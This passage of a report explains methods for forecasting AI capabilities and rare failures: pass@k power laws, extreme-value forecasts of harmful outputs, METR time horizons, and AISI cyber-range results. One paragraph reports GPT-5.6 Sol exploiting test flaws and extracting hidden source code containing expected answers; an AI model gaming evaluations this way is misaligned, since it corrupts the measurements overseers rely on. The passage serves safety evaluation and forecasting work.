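| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
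| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if its predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. This margin is generous, because in the refitted DeepMind formula, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters on the same data lowers the loss by only about 0.1. Those models were trained on other text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a successful forecast could be off in compute by as much as the method's full forecasting range. The main forecasts were well within the margin, although one GSM8K forecast made from less compute fell just outside it.

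Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which all the LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

Fine-tuning changes the models, so it can give information about a flat curve that extrapolation cannot. But Snell and colleagues do not know whether it speeds up the learning of an ability or brings out one that the model already has. They also expect it to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform. OpenAI reported a much longer, thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, but for a task on which smaller models had already begun to improve.

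### Small experiments and learned predictors

Work in 2026 has made small experiments more useful for predicting loss, but it has not solved the problem of forecasting abilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not find a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 they found one that accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters. Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. The share of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million.

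Extending the curves further was still unreliable. Fits to different samples of runs agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues therefore recommend using small experiments to choose between model designs, not to forecast abilities. If two designs learn from the same text and have equal ability at equal loss, the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach a given ability, so a researcher can choose it without knowing which abilities will appear.

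This reasoning fails for choosing between training texts, because changing the text changes the relationship between loss and ability. Small models may still help rank the texts. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small models often ranked texts differently from large ones, but that the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.92 with very low learning rates.

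*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a neural network to forecast test scores. The network learned from 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tests. To forecast a new run, it uses the scores from the first 20 percent of training and the probabilities the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its forecasts for the rest of training were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the standard method the true future loss. The network also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the standard curve.

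About 90 percent of the improvement came from learning how scores usually develop, and the rest from the token probabilities. Adding only the average loss did not improve on forecasts from past scores alone, which is evidence that averaging loses information about particular abilities. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since its 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the results. However, these are forecasts of how a run will continue, up to five times as far as the part already observed, and the tests are all multiple choice. These results do not show that the network can predict when a new ability will appear in a larger model.

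### What a trustworthy forecast needs

For a task that some models can already do, a forecaster needs to know which predictions determine the score and how the loss on those predictions changes with scale. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that models with the same validation loss can have different scores, and proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for an ability. On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster also needs to know which wrong options compete with the correct one. The curve should come from models with the same training text, answer format and later training as the target model, or from experiments that measure the effect of changing these conditions.

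Predicting scores on a task that no model can do yet requires knowing what the models lack. Testing each component skill separately could show which ones are missing. Researchers could then supply a missing component, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns, and see whether the model can do the rest. They would still have to predict the loss at which a larger model learns that component by itself. The fine-tuning method estimates this loss from the models' behavior, but a theory for calculating it from the training text would provide an independent check.

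Forecasters also need to test their methods on larger models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments on small models alone cannot show that results are predictable across scale. Developers could record a forecast and a range for each test before every large run, then count how often the results fall within range. A good record on tasks where scores were already rising would be much weaker evidence that forecasts are reliable for a task on which every earlier model had scored at chance.

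## Success rates over many attempts

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on a later try. If a computer can check the answers, one success is enough, so researchers measure the average share of problems solved within k attempts, called pass@k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that for most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of pass@k falls approximately as a power of k. When few problems remain unsolved, this quantity nearly equals the unsolved share (it is 0.051 when 5 percent are unsolved). The cause of this power law is known, and taking it into account improves forecasts of pass@k.

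### How exponentials average to a power law

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk) for small p. The chance of failure on any single problem therefore falls exponentially with k. The average over many problems depends on how p varies between them. Suppose the density of p across problems is C·p^(b−1) near p = 0, where C and b are positive constants.

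1. For large k, only problems with p close to zero still matter. The average failure is therefore about the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pk) over p.
2. Substitute u = pk. Then p^(b−1) dp becomes k^(−b)·u^(b−1) du.
3. The factor k^(−b) comes out of the integral. What remains, the integral of u^(b−1)·e^(−u), is a constant, Γ(b).

The average failure rate after k attempts is therefore C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), a power law with exponent b. The problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such problems is proportional to k^(−b). Random typing also turns exponentials into a power law, but it combines them differently.

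If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1 is exactly 1/(k + 1). The table compares this result with those for a single problem and for a set without the hardest 1 percent of problems.

| Attempts | One problem, p = 0.1 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | p spread evenly from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 99 | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
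| 999 | 2 × 10^−46 | 0.001 | 0.00000004 |

Leaving out the hardest 1 percent hardly changes the result after 9 attempts, but it destroys the power law by 999.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, if attempts are independent and the failure rate falls as k^(−b), the density of p must be proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. This power law therefore requires a particular distribution of difficulty, whereas Zipf's law is compatible with many mechanisms.

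### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues used two sets of records. In the first, Pythia models attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. In the second, collected by Hughes and colleagues, several chat models received repeated variations of 159 requests they were supposed to refuse. The exponents ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 for mathematics, rising with model size, and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the requests. In both sets, the single-attempt success rates had approximately the power-law tail near zero that the explanation requires.

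The best evidence comes from an exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so this model lacked the very low success probabilities that would have slowed the decline in the average.

Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted each problem separately and found exponential declines, but their method almost guaranteed this result. The usual estimate of pass@k for a problem depends only on how many attempts succeeded, not on their order, so it produces a nearly exponential curve from any record of attempts. The exponents for the weakest models should also be interpreted cautiously, because the derivation applies when few problems remain unsolved. According to the fitted formula, the largest Pythia model solves 87 percent of the problems within 10,000 attempts, but the smallest solves only 26 percent.

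The reason for this distribution of difficulty is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a power law. In either case, the exponent describes the model and the set of problems together, so a different set could change it. The power law must end on any finite test. Once k is much larger than 1/p for the hardest solvable problem, the failure rate falls exponentially, or levels off if the model cannot solve some problems.

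### Estimating difficulty instead of fitting a line

Extending a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes is an obvious but poor way to forecast pass@k, for reasons Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. All the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The power law may also not hold yet at small k. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5/k + 0.02/k^0.2. The first term dominates at small k, and a line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 has an exponent of 0.92. At k = 10,000, the second term dominates, and the failure rate forecast by the line is about 30 times too low.

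Estimating the distribution of p uses the number of successes on each problem, which the average discards. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested this method on artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of that from line fitting, equivalent to needing two to four orders of magnitude fewer attempts. On the real records, with all attempts included, the two methods gave similar exponents, so the advantage is in forecasting from small samples.

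Their method sorted the success rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues found that this gave too much weight to the hardest problems. They instead assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fitted it directly to the counts of successes. They also made more attempts at problems with few successes, because a problem with a 25 percent chance of success per attempt and one with a 75 percent chance are both almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts. In a comparison with a total budget of 10,000 attempts, their predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem than those of either earlier method. Line fitting often predicted success rates above 100 percent.

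These forecasts still depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of success rates across problems. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that however many problems the test contains, n attempts at each determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Pass@k for k above n depends on the averages of higher powers, which the data generally do not determine.

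Different distributions of p, the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt, can produce the same results when each problem gets only a few attempts. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in three attempts are equally likely. The same is true if half the problems have p = 0.211 and the other half have p = 0.789. Testing more problems with three attempts each could not distinguish the two cases, but after 30 attempts, an average of 3.2 percent of problems would remain unsolved in the first case and 0.04 percent in the second. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 attempts, in which one failure curve is a power law and the other eventually falls exponentially.

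They then used the records of Brown and colleagues to measure how much this matters in practice. For four combinations of model and test, they calculated the range of failure rates at k = 1,000 compatible with the results of 16 attempts per problem. The highest rate in the range was between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest, depending on the combination. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3 percent for the two mathematics combinations whose ranges had been widest.

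A particular forecast can fall outside even a narrow range. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, one problem had 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, while every other problem had a success rate above 20 percent. A beta distribution describes such an isolated problem poorly, and the forecast understated the remaining failure by a factor of at least 85. A forecaster who knows why the power law arises knows to measure the hardest problems, but still can't determine what lies below the lowest success rate the sample can detect.

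### Forecasting behavior too rare to test for

The same arithmetic applies to behavior that developers want to prevent. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the true rate could still be 0.3 percent, since about one in twenty such tests would show no failures at that rate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that is likely on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

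*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability p that each test query produces the behavior, instead of recording only whether one answer did. This gives more information about each query, because one with p = 0.001 usually looks harmless when tried once. The method extrapolates from the largest of these probabilities.

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
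2. Take the ten highest scores among the m test queries. Estimate the fraction of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction against the score.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n. Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

A straight line here means that −ln p for the riskiest of n queries falls as a power of n. Suppose −ln p is 12 for the riskiest query in 100 and 6 for the riskiest in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.000006 and 0.0025. If −ln p halves again with each further factor of ten, the probability is 0.05 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.22 for the riskiest in 100,000.

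The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction above a high score is approximately linear in the score. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this type by analogy to the scaling laws for loss. This analogy is weaker support than the derivation for repeated attempts. Even when the Gumbel limit is correct, a small sample may not reach far enough into the tail for the relationship to be linear.

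They tested forecasts of worst-case risk on sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and forecasts of the chance of at least one failure on sets of up to 500,000. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not only the highest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution of scores |
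|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests that the remaining forecasts missed by more than three orders on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for forecasts that assumed a normal distribution. These results are useful given so little data, but the longest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would require six.

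### What would break the forecast

The line describes only the kinds of queries in the test. If a rare and riskier kind is missing, the ten highest scores contain no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so the underestimates occurred without any change in how people used the models.

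A change in how the model is used would add another source of error. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. They note that users may use a model for new purposes and that adversaries may adapt their queries to it. An adversary who searches for the weakest point is not drawing queries at random, so the number of queries no longer determines how far into the tail the queries reach.

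Correlated queries cause a different problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a risk threshold as 1 − F^n, where F is the probability that a single query stays below it. This formula assumes that the queries are independent. If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance for 10,000 independent queries is 63 percent. If the queries instead come in 100 groups of 100 near-copies, the chance is only about 1 percent, but when one query exceeds the threshold, the other 99 in its group do too. Near-copies in the test are worse for the forecast, because the ten highest scores may all come from one query and its paraphrases. The line fitted to those scores then describes how the score changes when that query is reworded, not how it varies between different queries.

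Other methods estimate small probabilities without extending a line. Importance sampling tries inputs likely to cause the behavior and corrects for having chosen them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that it will probably fail if the search finds no such input. They therefore also fitted distributions to a model's internal activity and used them to calculate how often the model would produce the output. One version assumes that uncorrelated parts of that activity are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this assumption as a possible source of bias at probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

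Schwarzer and Niekum instead changed the models by penalizing the forecast's error during training. This reduced the forecast's squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring the highest probabilities after release and refit the line as queries accumulate. That would make the forecast less vulnerable to changes in use, but a rare enough kind of query could still cause a failure before it appeared in the data.

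## Trends in dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI companies want to know when AI systems will be able to break into well-defended networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or do AI research on their own. Forecasts usually plot measures of these abilities against a model's release date rather than its compute or loss. The points often lie close to a smooth curve, which is easy to extend. But many things change from year to year, so a curve plotted against time is harder to explain than one plotted against compute.

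### From a power law in compute to an exponential in time

Suppose a model's reducible loss is K·C^(−γ), where C is training compute and K is a constant. Suppose also that compute grows exponentially, so that C = C₀·e^(gt) after t years. Putting the second formula into the first gives

K·C₀^(−γ)·e^(−γgt)

If compute grows exponentially at rate g, the reducible loss falls exponentially at rate γg, where γ is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.178, which the refitted DeepMind constants imply, and compute that quadruples every year, the reducible loss falls by 22 percent a year. It would fall just as fast with half the exponent and a sixteenfold increase in compute every year. A plot of loss against time shows only the product γg, so nobody can recover the scaling exponent from it.

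If compute grows exponentially over time, an ability that grows as a power of compute would too. Compute grows as chips get faster and companies spend more on them, but abilities also improve as algorithms get more out of each operation and developers do more training after the first stage on general text. The table gives three invented explanations for an ability that doubles every seven months. All three assume that every year compute quadruples and better algorithms triple how much each operation contributes.

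| What the ability depends on | Exponent needed to fit the trend | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0.86 | None, because growth stops |
| Compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency | 0.48 | 16 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency alone | 1.08 | 7 months |

The accounts fit past data equally well and give the same predictions as long as every input keeps growing at its previous rate. Extrapolating the trend assumes that the inputs will keep growing at those rates.

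### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, use an estimate.
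2. Have the model attempt each task six times, and score the results automatically.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t.

The curve has the form

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b sets the steepness. The ratio of failures to successes is (t/h)^b, which is a power law in the length of the task. If h is one hour and b is 1, for example, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

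A two-hour horizon means that a model is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It does not measure how long the model works, and the model's chance on any particular task may be far from even. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The fitted curve of success against task length slopes gently largely because it averages over tasks that a given model either can or cannot do.

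### Seven months or four

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon, then about one hour, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's results for November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The table extends the one-hour horizon of March 2025 by 20 months.

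| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours |

Extending the original trend gives about a quarter of the reported value and doesn't reach 27 hours until the end of 2027. A doubling time of four months gives a value close to the reported one. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months gives a value that is too high, so the two November figures do not fit a single trend line starting at one hour. The new tasks may be part of the reason, because changing the tasks can shift the whole curve.

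When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The choice of starting date affects the estimate even more. With the new tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onward, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. A single exponential would give the same figure each time, apart from noise.

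In METR's original paper, an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. But most of the faster growth came later, so the comparison needs repeating. METR rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and small changes in the early data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

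Measuring tasks in human time can also distort the apparent speed of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for the models than shorter ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so the growth between them includes this easier range. Growth since March 2025 does not, so it is more impressive than the same number of doublings in earlier years.

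The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift the forecast date of any given horizon by more than four months, even if the growth rate is right. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope too.

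Cheating also makes time horizon estimates uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

One forecast based on the trend has held up reasonably well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra adjusted it upward in case growth had sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the forecast looked much too low by March, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon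 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's median but comes from different tasks.

METR's trend covers self-contained tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it does not establish that models can do 27 hours of ordinary work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the November update METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

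Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80 percent reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, horizons on internal work would lag those on the benchmark by about a year and a half at the current doubling time. But Naam also reports that the gap is widening, which would mean that the two trends have different slopes and the lag is not constant.

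### Epoch's combined capability scale

A single test is of little use for a long trend, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the scores of 179 models. They assumed that a model with capability m scores

1/(1 + e^(−α(m − d)))

on a benchmark with difficulty d, where α is larger when the benchmark's questions are closer to one another in difficulty. They then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

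The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises with capability, and fitted a horizon of e^(3.69m − 4.58) minutes, where m is capability. A year's gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

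A partial check on this forecast starts from GPT-5, which had a capability of 2.65 when it came out in August 2025. Adding 15 months of growth gives 3.34 in November 2026, which the formula converts to a time horizon of 38 hours, compared with METR's 27. The two figures agree fairly well given the uncertainty in the level, but this is not independent confirmation, because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's horizons. They also point out that their forecast does not model what drives the trend.

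Under this formula, steady progress can look sudden on a single test. Going from 10 to 90 percent requires α(m − d) to rise by 4.4. If m rises by 0.55 units a year, this takes eight years when α is 1 but less than ten months when α is 10. Scores therefore jump on a benchmark whose questions are very similar in difficulty and climb slowly on a more varied one, even though the models improve at the same rate.

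The scale is least reliable for tests that no model can yet pass. Almost all scores on the newest benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. Forecasts of when models will pass such a test would then tend to be too late, which is the more dangerous error if the test measures a harmful ability.

The scale also doesn't show why progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that several capability measures began rising faster in 2024, as the first reasoning models appeared. The acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. In November 2026, METR assessed progress inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about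 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the difference.

The curve alone cannot establish that AI labor caused the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the same effort may also have begun to yield more progress, for example through better reinforcement learning. The distinction matters for forecasts because only the AI labor explanation involves a feedback loop in which better models speed up work on their successors. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fit it well. METR had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted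 most of what METR found informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI labor.

### A simulated network that fell all at once

Average performance can follow a trend even when performance on a particular task changes abruptly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can break into them without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its two successors succeeded in every completed run.

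In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports counts of 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Eleven successes in 11 runs would be unlikely with a true success rate below about 76 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol had ten attempts, failing all of them would be unlikely with a true rate above 26 percent.

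All-or-nothing scoring can explain part of the rise in success rate from 26 to 76 percent. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and failing any step stops it, just as one wrong token spoils an exact match. If the chain is long and its steps are independent and equally hard, this rise requires the failure rate per step to fall about fivefold. That is less dramatic than going from never succeeding to always succeeding, but still a large improvement between successive models. Real attackers can also retry a step or go around it, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

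Graded tests support the same reading. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on three sets of security tasks. Irregular takes the FrontierCyber challenges from real software and hardware, and uses CyScenarioBench to test whole attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
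| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could complete more than a quarter of the attack scenarios, so it already had much of the ability that Zero Energy requires. GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled most of its scores and more than quadrupled one. This looks like a large, uneven gain rather than an entirely new ability. The difficulty labels may be unreliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. A record of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got inside Zero Energy would be more direct evidence than scores on other tests.

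The test conditions also affect the result. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The error made the range easier than AISI intended, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error does not explain why only the newer models got through.

Time limits also affect when a capability seems to appear. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With a 24-hour limit, it would have failed at least half of its runs, and the jump would have seemed to come with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median was 15.4 hours and $168. On AISI's earlier ranges, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Failure within a fixed limit therefore does not show that a model lacks the ability.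 Time and cost can still show improvement after success rates reach 100 percent, as they did between the two Astra models, when both fell by more than 60 percent.

AISI had other warning signs besides Zero Energy. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and also got through an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Anyone following the whole series could have seen that models might soon break into harder networks, but not which model would break into Zero Energy, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on that network.

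### Thresholds and safety margins

Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High, one level lower. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its launch in November 2026, and AISI thinks its own results support this rating for both Astra models. The Zero Energy results support the rating but aren't enough to establish it, because they come from a simulated network rather than many real critical systems.

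The rating affects what OpenAI does before release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions on cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers risky. Capability tests with safeguards off measure what would happen if these protections failed, but measuring how often they fail requires a separate test.

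Evaluators rely more on judgment when assessing thresholds for autonomous research. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR used its own tests, a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers. No point on the time-horizon curve corresponds to full automation, so extending the curve cannot replace this kind of assessment.

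Biological threats are harder still to forecast from these trends. METR's tasks come mainly from other fields, and a computer cannot automatically check whether someone has carried out a laboratory procedure correctly. A shorter doubling time for software tasks is a reason to test biological abilities more often, but it does not measure how quickly those abilities are improving. The danger also depends on existing barriers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend judging capabilities by whether they change existing risks, for instance by weakening current biosecurity safeguards.

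In a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around. They propose concrete triggers for reassessing policy, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. If that means 80 hours of work, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to the trigger in about six months at the current doubling time, or 11 months at the older one. Annual assessments would be too slow in either case, as Sarma and colleagues warn. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so AI systems might reach the trigger later.

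Trends are most useful for deciding how early to act. A company might want safeguards in place before any of its models has a true horizon of 40 hours. If it tests every three months and needs another three to prepare the safeguards, it has to allow for six months of growth in the horizon.

| | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in six months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Margin after allowing for a 2.3-fold measurement error | 4.2 times | 7.3 times |
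| Measured horizon at which to start preparing | 9.6 hours | 5.5 hours |

A company that set its margin in March 2025 and never updated it would start preparing too late. Testing more often and preparing safeguards in advance both reduce the margin a company needs.

This is the best case for using trends as a warning system, because the company needs to know only how much growth could happen before its next test, not what causes it. But ability grows in steps, because companies release separate models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its estimated horizon, which would use up most of the 3.2-fold allowance for growth. Cyber ability has also grown in steps. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the most severe flaws the model found were already within GPT-5.5's reach and so did not mark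 a new threshold. Less than five months after METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI was testing a model that OpenAI would rate Critical.

Different decisions therefore call for different evidence.

| What a developer or government needs to know | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| How soon models will do longer checkable tasks | A time-horizon trend, provided its inputs keep growing |
| Whether a model is close to completing an attack | Graded tests of the separate steps |
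| Whether it can complete one now | Full attacks with safeguards off and a generous budget |
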